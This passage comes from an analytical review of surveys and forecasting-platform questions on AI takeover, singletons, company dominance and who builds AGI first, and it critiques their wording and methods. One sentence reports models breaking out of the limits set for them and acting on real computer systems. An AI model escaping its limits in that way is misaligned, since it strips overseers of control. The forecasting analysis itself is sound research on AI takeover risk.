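If all 79 people had ticked "very unlikely", taking the midpoint of the range would have given an average of 12.5% on the first scale and 5% on the second. The first scale has no option for someone like Hanson, who puts his takeover scenario at much less than one percent. If a few people tick "very unlikely" but mean one in a thousand, their answers therefore lower the average much less than they should.

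Kilian and colleagues then combined the ratings in pairs by averaging them, which makes it even harder to read off the chance of a particular future. In their example, human-level AGI has a likelihood of 51% and a competitive takeoff 55%, so the pair gets 53%. If the ratings were probabilities, the chance of both could be no higher than 51%, the chance of the less likely one. Similarly, a fast takeoff (45%) and centralised AI (38%) would average 41.5%, but the chance of both could be at most 38%, and would be about 17% if the two were independent. Kilian and colleagues call the scenario with this second pair "Emergence" and describe it as somewhat unlikely but with a very high impact.

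Kilian said in an online discussion that the survey was "rather ambiguous" and a first attempt. The order of the three ratings is more trustworthy than their size. However respondents interpreted the labels, they found several companies advancing at a similar pace more plausible than one laboratory alone, and they thought the single-laboratory scenario would matter most if it happened.

### Shares of a catastrophe

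In 2021 Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett surveyed researchers in AI safety and governance about how AI might cause an existential catastrophe. Respondents assumed that such a catastrophe had happened and divided the probability among several scenarios, including the one in Bostrom's book, in which a single AI becomes capable of taking over the world. Because respondents assumed a catastrophe, the share they gave this scenario is not an estimate of the overall chance that one AI will dominate.

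Suppose two respondents both give that scenario 20%, but one thinks the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10% and the other thinks it is 50%. The first then believes there is a 2% chance of a catastrophic takeover by a single AI, and the second believes there is a 10% chance.

Even the 2% is only part of the first respondent's dominance probability, because an actor might also come to dominate without causing a catastrophe:

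P(dominance) = P(catastrophe) × P(dominance, given catastrophe) + P(no catastrophe) × P(dominance, given no catastrophe).

The first term is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, if nobody dominates in any of the other catastrophic scenarios. The second is 0.9 times the probability that one company or country dominates if there is no catastrophe, which the survey didn't ask for. The same answer is therefore compatible with a total anywhere from 2%, if the respondent thinks domination without a catastrophe is impossible, to 92%, if the respondent thinks it is certain.

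### Surveys of machine-learning authors

The research group AI Impacts has run the largest surveys of people who publish at the main machine-learning conferences, with 738 respondents in 2022 and 2,778 in autumn 2023. To study explosive progress, it asked whether AI will make technology advance much faster once it does most of the research. The answers are relevant to takeoff speed, but they don't show whether respondents expect one company to dominate, because someone who expects explosive progress could also expect several companies to advance at the same pace.

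The survey also measured concern about people misusing AI to gain or keep power. PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* reports that 73% of the researchers had "substantial" or "extreme" concern about authoritarian misuse and 71% about AI widening economic inequality. Neither figure is a probability, and a researcher might be extremely concerned about something with a 5% chance of happening because it would be so bad. Authoritarian misuse could also happen without any one country dominating, for example if 40 dictators each used AI to control their own population.

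The 2023 answers show how much wording can matter. Between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction, depending on how AI Impacts asked. The gap was far larger for dates. The researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, and the same chance that all occupations would be fully automatable by 2116. These milestones differ, but hardly enough to explain a 69-year gap. Answers about dominance could be just as sensitive to wording, such as whether respondents are asked if one actor "has decisive power" or if all the others "have lost the ability to resist".

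The answers can also change quickly between surveys. The 2047 date was 13 years earlier than the matching date in the 2022 survey, and the 2116 date was 48 years earlier. So a dominance probability from 2022 would have been a poor guide to what similar respondents thought a year later.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panels

The Forecasting Research Institute studies how to improve forecasts by experts and by "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record on short-range questions. Its early work on AI was about extinction and catastrophe. Its 2022 tournament, which Hadshar and the institute later summarised, rewarded forecasters for accurately predicting other people's forecasts and for writing good arguments, to give them an incentive on questions that nobody can score for decades.

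In a follow-up survey after the tournament, the institute asked participants to estimate the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, assuming AGI by 2070. The 78 superforecasters who answered had given a median of 0.225% without that assumption, and their median rose to 1% with it. The AI experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. If conditions have a similar effect on estimates of dominance, the results of a survey question that didn't specify whether to assume AGI could easily be off by a factor of three or four.

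In 2023 the institute had 11 people who were worried about AI argue with 11 sceptics for eight weeks. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports when each group expected AI to displace humans as the main force determining the future, a question somewhat closer to dominance. The worried group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. But the question doesn't distinguish between one AI and millions of competing ones. Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about AI takeover, and admit that their definition of it may not match people's intuitions about which futures are good or bad.

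In 2025 the institute began a larger project, a panel that answers forecasting questions every month, and published the first full report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), that November. Its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, says the average expert gives a 23% chance to rapid AI progress by 2030 and a 28% chance to slow progress. In the rapid scenario, AI does years of research in days or weeks and outperforms any human software engineer. The forecast covers what AI will be able to do but not how companies will compare, so someone who expects rapid progress might expect one company to be far ahead or ten to be level.

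A reader objected that these figures were not probabilities. The institute had asked what *percentage of the panel* would pick each scenario as the best match for events at the end of 2030. One panellist might answer 23% for rapid progress because they are sure progress will be on the border between moderate and rapid, and expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid. Another might give the same answer because they see a 23% chance of progress so rapid that everyone will agree on it. The institute acknowledged problems with its presentation and promised to change it.

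The same ambiguity would be worse in a question about dominance. People already disagree about whether a world run by one company's AI under several governments is unipolar. If a survey asked what share of experts will say in 2035 that one actor is dominant, the answers would reflect both how likely respondents think dominance is and how much they expect experts to disagree about what the word means.

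### Two newer surveys about power

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's responses. The 272 experts considered 24 risks, including "power centralization", and for each they divided their probability among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. Power centralization was one of five areas in which their estimated chance of catastrophic harm stayed above 10% even if companies and governments made reasonable, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. According to MIT Sloan, the estimates cover the five years from the study, which took place in late 2025.

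The bar for a catastrophe is fairly low, which makes a 10% chance by about 2030 less alarming than it sounds beside most of the personal estimates. *Prioritizing risks from AI*, a summary of the study, sets the bar at more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation. A few large AI companies that together overcharged their customers by $20 billion a year for five years would roughly reach the financial threshold without any of them dominating the world. A company that took over and ruled kindly, however, might do no catastrophic harm. All 24 risks scored above 5% in the same scenario, so the score for power centralisation stands out less than it would alone.

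The other survey comes from American national security circles. For *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) invited 350 people and received 111 completed surveys between April and July 2026. Two of the report's four authors work at the Forecasting Research Institute. One item concerns a shift in power between countries. Respondents ranked their top three concerns about military AI, and the third-highest overall was that an adversary's AI would erode American technological superiority. Their biggest concern was that AI would speed up operations beyond what human commanders can follow.

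The ranking averages the points each item receives, with three for a first place, two for a second and one for a third. An officer who thinks the erosion of American superiority is 90% likely and one who thinks it is 10% likely but disastrous could both rank it first. The item is also about the United States losing a lead, which might produce a Chinese-dominated world or a more equal one.

On another question, 54% expected AI to increase the risk of escalation between the United States and China, and 7% expected it to reduce that risk. Some of those who chose neither answer said it would depend on which country holds the advantage. One respondent doubted in a written comment that the contest to build the most advanced AI is the decisive one. The respondent thought more might depend on whose models third countries adopt for their governments and armed forces, which could make a country dominant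 even if it never had the best AI.

The survey's median respondent also gave a 33% chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years, a figure newspapers could easily misreport as the probability of an AI takeover. Answers clustered towards the extremes, with the middle half running from 15% to 75%, perhaps partly because respondents interpreted "outside human control" differently. Of those who answered, 87% put the chance at 10% or higher, but only 26% gave a chance that high to an AI catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050, so many of them must have had in mind a loss of control much milder than a takeover. Within weeks of the survey's close, several AI developers and testers reported that models had broken out of the limits set for them and acted on real computer systems. Someone reading the phrase literally could say that AI had already operated outside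 human control, though none of these incidents gave an AI dominance.

### Who chooses to answer

People who spend most of their time thinking about advanced AI are more likely to answer surveys about it, and they tend to have stronger views. The clearest example is an early survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) reports that 31% of the people they invited responded, compared with 64% of those at a conference on AGI. The conference group made up 72 of the 170 respondents, which implies that only about 22% of everyone else responded. The conference-goers also typically expected human-level AI earlier than the others, so their higher response rate made the overall forecast earlier.

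Kilian and colleagues approached universities, AI companies, and risk analysts in defence and intelligence, but they also sought volunteers at conferences on existential risk and on internet forums. One forum post, *AI Alternative Futures*, asks readers for "community perspectives". People who said they had only basic knowledge gave widely scattered ratings, while those with more experience stayed closer to the average. The published averages don't show whether experts and beginners disagreed about centralised AI in particular. Only a little over half as many people answered the impact questions as the likelihood questions, and Kilian and colleagues suspect that many experts found the impact questions too speculative. The impact score of 75 for centralised AI may therefore mostly reflect the views of people who were more comfortable with speculation.

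Organisers can also influence the result through their choice of guests. In February 2026, 59 people at a summit for leaders of the existential risk field agreed to share their survey answers. Of these, 43 wanted the field to put more resources into preventing people from using AI to take over, while the group slightly favoured putting fewer into preventing takeovers by AI itself. A critic pointed out that widely read memos at the event had promoted this change of priorities. The organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading them. The same survey gave a median of 25% for "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment" before 2100, but respondents disagreed on what disempowerment meant. One respondent's definition excluded any future in which human preferences still had a major influence. By that standard, a completely unipolar world ruled by one human dictator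 might not count.

The institute's 2023 project, which chose its two groups because they disagreed, shows how much selection can matter. After eight weeks of discussion, the worried group's median for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%. A survey of ten of these people could report a median near either number, depending on which group supplied nine of them. The sceptics spent more time on the project, with a median of 80 hours against 31 for the worried group.

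The national security survey had a response rate of about 32%, helped by a $150 payment. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recruited through their professional networks and participants' suggestions, and warn that people who consider AI an important policy issue may be overrepresented. Among respondents, 85% deal with the risks or opportunities of AI in their jobs, and all were based in the United States. A US-only sample matters more for dominance than for most subjects, because Chinese officials would hardly describe a shrinking American lead as a threat and might give quite different odds on who will be ahead.

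## Forecasting-platform questions about a single dominant AI or company

Metaculus has asked about dominance more directly than the surveys did, and its forecasters give very different answers to similar-sounding questions. In November 2025, they gave a 33% chance that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy as much as the industrial revolution did, would result in a singleton, but only a 6% chance that a single AI company would dominate the world economy five years after AGI. The two questions are about different outcomes and rest on different assumptions, which could explain most of the gap.

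### Three questions on Metaculus

Metaculus' *Will transformative AI result in a singleton* (2023) opened in November 2023 and is scheduled to resolve on 1 January 2050. The other two questions opened in July 2024 and are scheduled to resolve on 1 January 2036. Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, will a single AI company dominate the world* (2024) is about economic power, and *Five years after AGI, will an AI company be a military power?* (2024), by the Metaculus user will_aldred, is about armed force.

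| Event | Date of the forecast | Forecasters | Community prediction (middle half of forecasts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI results in a singleton | October 2024 to February 2025 | 54 | 50% (17–74%) |
| | November 2025 | 59 | 33% |
| One AI company dominates the world economy | October 2024 | 32 | 7% |
| | December 2024 to February 2025 | 54 | 7% (2–16%) |
| | July 2025 | 58 | 3% (1–14%) |
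| | November 2025 | – | 6% |
| An AI company is a military power | January to February 2025 | 55 | 10% (5–26%) |
| | November 2025 | 59 | 6% |

The titles of the two company questions set no thresholds. A company might "dominate" the world economy by producing more than half of world output, or by producing a tenth and controlling the computing power everyone else needs. Being a "military power" is a lower bar than dominance, since many states are military powers and none dominates the world. If a company would have to be a military power to take over by force, the 6% is better read as an upper limit on the probability of such a takeover than as an estimate of it.

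Forecasters were much less confident that the military balance between states would survive. *Five years after AGI, will nuclear deterrence no longer hold?* (will_aldred, 2024) had a forecast of 30% from 34 forecasters by October 2025. Together, the two forecasts suggest that people expect governments, not companies, to own any weapons that upset deterrence.

All the "five years after AGI" questions come from Metaculus' *Five Years After AGI* (2024), a series that assumes AGI does not cause human extinction. This assumption changes little for most Metaculus forecasters, since the combined estimate of 168 of them in October 2026 was a 1% chance that humans would be extinct five years after AGI. It matters much more for a pessimist such as the organiser, who gave a personal probability of doom of around 60% in *'Five Years After AGI' Focus Week happening over at Metaculus*. If all of that were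 extinction within five years, a 6% chance of a dominant company if humans survive would be a 2.4% chance overall (0.4 × 6%).

### What the singleton question counts

Jacob Pfau, an alignment researcher at the UK's AI Security Institute, quoted the resolution rule in an online comment when the forecast stood at 45%. The question resolves yes if, within five years of the first transformative AI going into use, over half of world economic output is attributable to the single most powerful AI system. To count as transformative, an AI must raise the world's growth rate to 20–30% a year.

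The Metaculus user nostramus quotes a fuller version of the same definition from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. The industrial revolution made growth about ten times faster, and the world economy now grows at 2–3% a year, so to count as transformative, an AI must be able to raise growth to 20–30% a year *if people use it everywhere it would be profitable*. An AI could therefore qualify even if actual growth were much lower, for example because regulators or cautious managers delayed its adoption.

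This rule measures economic weight and has little to do with a singleton in Bostrom's sense. If one AI did 60% of the world's work for thousands of competing firms and 200 independent governments, the question would resolve yes even though nobody had supreme authority. A world government founded by treaty would not count, and neither would an AI that ruled by force but left most production to people and other machines.

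The share of output "attributable" to an AI may also be hard to determine. National accounts record output by firm and industry, not by the tools used. If a surgeon operates on an AI's advice, somebody has to decide how much of the operation's value to attribute to the AI. Developers also replace their models every few months and sell them in several sizes, so the share could depend on whether a family of models counts as one system.

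### How 33% and 6% can both be reasonable

The singleton question assumes that very fast growth is possible. Without it, a company could hardly dominate the world economy within five years. Suppose a company produces 1% of world output when AGI arrives, and "dominate" means producing more than half. If everyone else's output keeps growing at 3% a year, the company must become about 115 times as large in five years to match their combined output. World output would have to grow by about 18% a year on average.

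Metaculus forecasters expect much slower growth. In October 2026 their median forecast for world economic growth five years after AGI was 7.41%, and the middle half of forecasts ran from 3.38% to 11.6%, though only 35 people had answered. Growth of 7.41% a year would make world output 43% larger after five years. For the company to produce half of that, everyone else's output would have to fall by about 28%, so the company would need to take over a large amount of existing business.

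That is possible. Another 28 forecasters expected only 39.7% of the US population to have jobs five years after AGI, compared with around 60% in recent years, so they evidently expect AI to take over a lot of existing work. But several companies' AIs could share that work. If world output grew by 20–30% a year, by contrast, it would be 2.5 to 3.7 times as large after five years, and one system could reach half of it through new production alone. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* considers another source of growth, the resources of space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth. Exploiting those resources would probably take longer than five years.

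The two questions also cover periods that start at different times. In October 2026, the Metaculus median for the first general AI was November 2030. *When will we have transformative AI?* (will_aldred and Matthew_Barnett, 2023), also on Metaculus, had considerably later medians of June 2037 in July 2025 and September 2043 in November 2025. A version saved by Longterm Wiki in February 2026 showed May 2040. On these medians, the five years after AGI would be over before transformative AI existed.

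The singleton and company questions can also resolve differently depending on who gets the money. Suppose the world produces $200 trillion a year, and one AI system accounts for $110 trillion of it through thousands of firms that rent it. If the developer charges 5% of that value, it earns $5.5 trillion, which is less than 3% of world output. The singleton question would resolve yes, but the company question would probably resolve no. A developer that had let everyone download the system would earn even less. If a government had taken over the project, there might be no dominant company. In November 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 20% chance that the US government would take control of an American AI company or project before 2029.

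These differences can be put together in one calculation:

P(company dominates) = P(transformative AI in time) × P(one system produces over half, given that) × P(its owner dominates, given both) + P(a company dominates in some other way).

The singleton forecast supplies only the second factor, 33%. If transformative AI has a 50% chance of arriving in time, and the owner of a system that produces over half dominates in a third of cases, the product is 0.5 × 0.33 × 0.33, or about 5.5%. That leaves half a percentage point for companies that dominate in some other way, perhaps with several systems that together produce more than half. The first and third factors are illustrative, but neither is extreme.

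Metaculus forecasts conflict on the even chance. The growth question implies at most about a one-in-four chance of growth above 11.6%, so the chance of 20% growth must be lower. If it were 15%, the first two factors alone would bring the result down to 5%, and the owner would have to dominate nearly every time. But on a separate question, 66 forecasters expected the first year with world output at least 25% above every earlier year to come about four years after AGI (median 4.07 in February 2026). If both medians were right, and the growth question's 7.41% were an average over five years, one year of 25% growth would leave about 3.4% for each of the other four. Hardly anybody expects that pattern. More likely, the two groups disagree about how fast the economy will change or had different kinds of AGI in mind.

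### The disagreement that remains

Some people cannot consistently accept both the 33% and the 6%. Someone who gives a 90% chance to transformative AI arriving in time, and an 80% chance to the leading system's owner coming to dominate, should put the company question at about 24% or more (0.9 × 0.33 × 0.8). They would have to raise the 6%, lower the 33% or change one of their other beliefs. Part of the remaining dispute is therefore about how quickly growth follows AGI and how much of the gain the developer can keep.

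Forecasters also disagree widely within the singleton question. In early 2025 a quarter of the forecasts were at or below 17% and a quarter were at or above 74%. Everyone was answering the same question, so different conditions can't explain the spread, though some forecasters may have read the rule differently. Disagreement about takeoff speed could be one reason. In October 2026, 357 Metaculus forecasters gave a median of 28.1 months between a weak form of AGI and the first superintelligence, and the middle half of forecasts ranged from 8 months to nearly 10 years.

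### Manifold's singleton market

The highest estimate comes from Manifold, a site where people bet play money. Its market *There will be only one superintelligence for a sufficiently long period* is on Anthis's proposition that a lone superintelligence will become more powerful than any single government. The market stood at 64% with 18 traders in both April and December 2025. The total amount traded was 321 units of play money, less than a third of the 1,000 that Manifold gave each new user. The market closes in 2300.

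The question's creator will settle it by personal judgement, taking Anthis's clarifications into account. One participant objected that two AIs might each be superintelligent in different fields. Anthis replied that superintelligence here means a kind of AGI, because otherwise the question would need exceptions for the single fields in which today's AIs excel.

The market's 64% is compatible with Metaculus' 33% because the market doesn't require the AI to produce half of world output, or to do anything within five years. The 64% is also weak support for Anthis's 75%, because the market's creator wrote the rules so that Anthis would be comfortable betting at that probability, and anyone looking up the market could read Anthis's arguments below it.

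### Few forecasters, distant dates and small rewards

Fewer than 60 people had forecast on the singleton question as of November 2025, compared with about 1,900 who have forecast when the first general AI will arrive. In a group that small, a few people can change the result substantially. The forecast fell by 17 percentage points while the number of forecasters rose by only five. Recent forecasts count for more, so the drop could have happened without most of the group becoming more sceptical.

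The median also hides a minority with much higher estimates. In October 2024 the 32 Metaculus forecasters on the company question had a median of 7% but a mean of 14.1%. For illustration, 27 people at 7% and five at about 52% would give both figures. Quoting the mean instead of the median would roughly double the reported probability of a dominant company.

The scheduled resolution dates may also come too early. If AGI arrived in November 2030, the company question would be ready to settle in November 2035, weeks before its scheduled date. If AGI arrived a year later, the scheduled date would pass first. Similarly, if transformative AI arrived in 2047, only three of the singleton question's five years would pass before 2050. Metaculus could extend the dates, but a forecaster who assumes that it will resolve a question as no when time runs out has a reason to give a lower probability.

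Forecasters have little to gain from careful work on such questions. The "five years after AGI" series offered no prize money, and any reputation earned on Metaculus would arrive years later. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) studies how this delay can distort answers when the resolution date depends on the outcome, by comparing Metaculus questions of that kind with ones that have fixed dates. The singleton question could resolve yes as soon as one system passed half of world output, but it could resolve no only after the full five years. An impatient forecaster can therefore gain by leaning towards yes.

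The effect could be large under the logarithmic scoring that Metaculus uses. If a forecaster believes the chance is 20% but values the later score only half as much as the earlier one, the best number to enter is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or 33%. Few people are likely to discount later scores that heavily or to calculate their entry this way. The company question, going by its title, doesn't create this incentive, since either answer comes five years after AGI.

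The creator of Manifold's *Which Scott Aaronson AI world will come to pass?* also warned that its date, 2150, was too late for profit-seeking bets. The market offers five futures sketched by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Its 77 traders gave a total of 16% to the two bad ones, in which AI does great harm or causes human extinction or something similar. On Metaculus' *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024), which has a date of 2050, 220 forecasters gave those two 41%. Manifold's extra century would normally raise the chance of a catastrophe, so the gap probably has more to do with who uses each site or when they answered.

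Ambiguous wording adds to the uncertainty. Pfau guessed that a third of the AI questions on Metaculus, and two thirds of those on Manifold, were unclear enough to shift Pfau's own probability by more than 10%. A shift of ten percentage points would be larger than the forecast for a dominant company. Some questions may never get an answer. One user of Manifold's *Which AI future will we get?* thought this was the most likely result for that question, because AI would keep improving without reaching a clear turning point.

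### How accurate the platforms have been on AI

None of these questions has an answer yet, so the only track record comes from shorter-term, clearer questions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) concludes that forecasting platforms are well calibrated on short-term, well-specified questions, meaning that events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. It is unclear whether this holds for vaguer questions about the distant future. The review also notes that the Metaculus median for AGI moved from 50 years away in 2020 to less than ten by 2025. Forecasts of what happens after AGI could shift just as much.

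In 2023, Metaculus examined its own record on AI and found that its forecasts clearly beat naive baselines. Critics had called its yes-or-no forecasts close to chance, citing an average Brier score of 0.207, but Metaculus argued that they had used only a small subset of its questions. The Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), so lower is better. Answering 50% every time scores 0.25, so 0.207 is better than a coin flip, but not by a wide margin. A forecaster who always said 71% and was right 71% of the time would score about the same.

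*An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions*, an outside check, found that forecasters had been too confident and that events surprised them in both directions. More recent results are encouraging for forecasts made about a year ahead on tests with exact scores. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, survey respondents' median forecast for the best score on RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning problems, was 1.1, and the actual score was 1.13. On SWE-Bench Verified, which tests whether AI can fix real software problems, they expected 88% and the result was 80.9%.

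Even a longer track record could mislead. Suppose ten questions ask whether something will happen by 2050, and one of the ten things happens in 2026. Only that question has an answer so far, and the answer is yes, so forecasters who gave all ten a low probability look too sceptical, even if the other nine things never happen. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) measured this effect in 435,259 Metaculus forecasts on 2,018 events. Including the 35 events that had outcomes ahead of schedule raised the frequency of yes outcomes by 1.47 percentage points.

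Metaculus' *What will the highest percentage of overall compute capacity* (2025) asks for the largest share of computing capacity that a single organisation will hold on 1 January 2028. In November 2025 the median of 85 forecasters was 25.4%. An organisation with a quarter of the world's computing power would not necessarily dominate anyone, but Metaculus will be able to score this question fairly soon. It is scheduled to resolve in July 2028, more than seven years before either company question.

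## Forecasts of which company or country first builds AGI

Forecasts of who will build AGI first give much higher probabilities than forecasts of who will dominate. In June 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave Alphabet (Google's parent company) a 33.1% chance of building AGI first, Anthropic (the maker of Claude) 26.4%, and OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) 21.6%, a total of 81% for three American companies. Forecasters on the same site gave only a 5% chance that any AI company would dominate the world economy five years after AGI.

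Forecasts about countries are much weaker than those about companies. The questions that name both the United States and China either have few participants or have rules that don't distinguish between the two countries. The most useful estimate for the United States therefore comes from adding up the forecasts for American companies.

### Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic

The Metaculus question *Who will develop the first artificial general intelligence?* opened in August 2025 and closes at the end of 2075. A similar but older Manifold market, *Who Will Be the First to Reveal Human-Level AGI?*, closes at the end of 2029.

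| Platform | Date | Alphabet | OpenAI | Anthropic | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold | April 2025 | 20% | 31% | 16% | 51 |
| Metaculus | Late October 2025 | 32.7% | 23.2% | 18% | 58 |
| Metaculus | Early November 2025 | 34.6% | 21.2% | 18.2% | 61 |
| Manifold | November 2025 | 24% | 29% | 12% | 60 |
| Metaculus | Late November 2025 | 35.2% | 21.5% | 17.7% | 61 |
| Metaculus | June 2026 | 33.1% | 21.6% | 26.4% | 78 |

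Another 20 people had joined the Metaculus question by October 2026, so the shares may have moved since June.

The main change is Anthropic's rise. According to Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026), OpenAI looked unstoppable through autumn 2025, then Google became the frontrunner as its Gemini models overtook OpenAI's, and by spring 2026 Anthropic had passed OpenAI in revenue from business customers after its coding tool went viral. Anthropic's gain on Metaculus fits this account, but the rest of the table fits less well. Metaculus forecasters already had Alphabet more than nine points ahead of OpenAI in October 2025, when the press still favoured OpenAI.

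Between late November and June, Anthropic's share rose by 8.7 points, Alphabet's fell by 2.1 and OpenAI's hardly changed. The three companies' combined share rose from 74.4% to 81.1%, so most of Anthropic's gain came from the less favoured candidates. Forecasters seem to have become more confident that one of these three will build AGI first. But 17 people joined the question in that time, and newcomers who favoured Anthropic could explain part of the change.

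Manifold's traders favoured OpenAI to build AGI first in both April and November 2025. One trader who bet against OpenAI complained that people were "bullish on OpenAI for no reason at all" while Anthropic was hiring away OpenAI's staff. Around December 2025, The Information reported that Google DeepMind, Alphabet's AI laboratory, was the favourite in two Manifold markets. Either OpenAI lost its lead within weeks or different Manifold markets had different favourites.

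Manifold's rules also make its forecast slightly different. An AI counts as AGI if it performs at least as well as human professionals in at least 95% of the remote jobs that existed in 2024. If nobody has built one by 2030, the market resolves in favour of whoever has made the most progress. Metaculus' median date for AGI, November 2030, is after that deadline, so this fallback will probably decide the result. A trader could therefore bet on Google because they expect it to be ahead at the end of 2029, without having any opinion about AGI.

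The Manifold winner must also be the first to *reveal* AGI, with a demonstration or other evidence that people can check. Metaculus asked forecasters how long the first AGI will have been running before the public learns of it, as historians eventually judge it. The median of 65 forecasters in October 2025 was 1,334 hours, or about eight weeks, and the middle half of forecasts ran from 11 days to nearly eight months. Suppose one company finishes its AGI on 1 March and keeps it secret for eight weeks, while a rival finishes on 1 April and reveals it the same day. The rival wins on Manifold, although the other company developed AGI first. A company that hoped to dominate by using its AGI secretly might never win this market.

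### Companies, governments and universities

Metaculus has a set of older questions about the kind of organisation that will build AGI first, all beginning *Will the research group that is responsible for developing the first AGI* (2021). The forecasts have barely changed in two years.

| First AGI comes from | October to December 2024 | July 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A for-profit corporation | 89% (125 forecasters) | 90% | 87% (129) |
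| A government project | 10% (90) | 11% | 11% (97) |
| A nationalised organisation | 12% (69) | – | – |
| A non-profit corporation | 10% | 8% | – |
| A university | 4% (92) | – | – |

In late 2024, the forecasts for companies, government projects, non-profits and universities added up to 113%. Each was a separate yes-or-no question, and the categories can overlap, since a for-profit company owned by a non-profit might count as both. The forecast for nationalised organisations was two points higher than the one for government projects. This is harder to explain, because an organisation that a government has taken over would normally be running a government project, but the gap is small and different groups of people answered the two questions.

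Forecasters are less sure that a company will be first when the milestone is transformative AI rather than AGI. On Metaculus' *What type of research group will develop the first transformative AI?* (2023), forecasters in July 2025 gave for-profit companies a 76% chance, governments 15%, non-profits and the open-source community 5% each, and universities 4%. They expected transformative AI to come years after AGI, which would give governments more time to take over a company or start their own project.

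Manifold's traders had similar views in November 2025, giving a 9% chance to a government or coalition of governments and 0.7% to universities, non-profits and independent researchers combined. In April 2026, 88 traders on Manifold's *Will AGI come from a company whose primary product involves selling a…* gave a 67% chance to companies that mainly sell outside developers access to their models. This group includes Google, OpenAI and Anthropic but not Apple or Tesla.

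Metaculus forecasters do expect governments to try to build AGI. In October 2026, the median of 91 forecasts for the launch of a "Manhattan/Apollo project toward AGI" was February 2028, nearly three years before the median date for AGI. They may think that companies will stay ahead of such a project, or that the government will pay companies to do the work and that the result won't count as a government project.

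### A much higher estimate for the US government

The highest estimate for a government comes from a workshop organised by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* (Anderson-Samways and Delaney, 2025) reports an average probability of 34% that a project led by the US government will build the first AI able to speed up AI research tenfold, assuming that somebody in the United States builds one by the end of 2035.

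Six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy took part, including people who had worked at the Department of Defense and the CIA. They gave estimates privately, then saw one another's numbers and reasons, looked at historical data, discussed their disagreements and answered again. The forecasters averaged 28% and the experts 40%. Each participant also gave a range they were 90% sure would contain the answer of an ideal forecaster with all available information. These ranges averaged 11% to 61%.

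The historical data covered 35 American innovations in five categories. The US government had led 78% of the megaprojects and 63% of the ambitious scientific technologies, but only 23% of past AI developments. A statistical tool that gave every category equal weight produced an estimate of 59%, so the participants must have given more weight to AI's own record, or to something else particular to AI, than to the record of megaprojects. Their estimates changed very little after discussion.

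Most of the gap between 34% and Metaculus' 11% could come from the definition of a government project. For Anderson-Samways and Delaney, the government leads if it decides when to start and stop development and then acquires the finished model. A private company can do all of the work. The participants divided their 34% among five arrangements:

| Arrangement | Probability | Would it count on Manifold? |
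|---|---|---|
| Government-led consortium of laboratories | 14% | Depends on who does the work |
| One private contractor | 9% | No |
| Government laboratory | 4% | Yes |
| Company nationalised partway through | 4% | Probably |
| Company compelled by law | 3% | No |

Manifold's rules exclude government-funded work that a private company mostly carries out. Under those rules, the workshop's estimate would fall to between 8% and 22%, depending on the consortium. Manifold's 9% and Metaculus' 11% are both within that range, although they also cover the Chinese government and all others. The broader definition is probably better for judging whether the US government could dominate through AI, because a government that controls a contractor's AGI has much the same power as one that built it.

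The participants also gave a 46% chance that the military or an intelligence agency would control the project, if there was one. That implies about a 16% chance (0.34 × 0.46) that a military or intelligence project would be first, again assuming an American system by 2035.

### The United States and China

The June 2026 Metaculus forecasts imply the following for American companies:

33.1% (Alphabet) + 26.4% (Anthropic) + 21.6% (OpenAI) = 81.1%.

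The total for American companies is at least 81%, because the remaining 19% includes other American companies. If they held half of that remainder, the total would be about 91%. Chinese companies, European companies, governments and everyone else together have at most 19%.

The minimum holds only if the shares of all the options add up to 100%, which Metaculus does not require. The shares in its question about the first transformative AI added up to 106%. The same excess here would lower the 81% to about 77%.

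Manifold's forecast is almost the same. In November 2025 its market had OpenAI at 29%, Google at 24%, Anthropic at 12%, xAI (Elon Musk's AI company) at 10% and Meta (the owner of Facebook) at 6%. These also add up to 81%. A Chinese company would come under "another specific company" (10%), and a Chinese state project under governments (9%).

Adding up the company forecasts by country counts Alphabet's AI as American, even though Google DeepMind is headquartered in London. Anderson-Samways and Delaney would also count it as American. They classify a system as American if the main decision-makers are American people or companies, or if an American entity owns the resulting intellectual property, wherever the data centres are.

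Three Manifold markets deal with countries more directly, and each has a different event.

Manifold's *Where will the "AI revolution" first take place?* gave the United States a 38% chance and China 22% in November 2025, when it had 24 traders. The winner is the first country whose economy grows at an annualised rate of over 30% for at least one quarter because of AI. That is growth of about 6.8% in three months, which a small country might reach by attracting a few very large AI businesses. This may be why Singapore was at 6%, higher than the whole European Union. The winner doesn't have to be the country that built the AI, and that country might be slow to use it.

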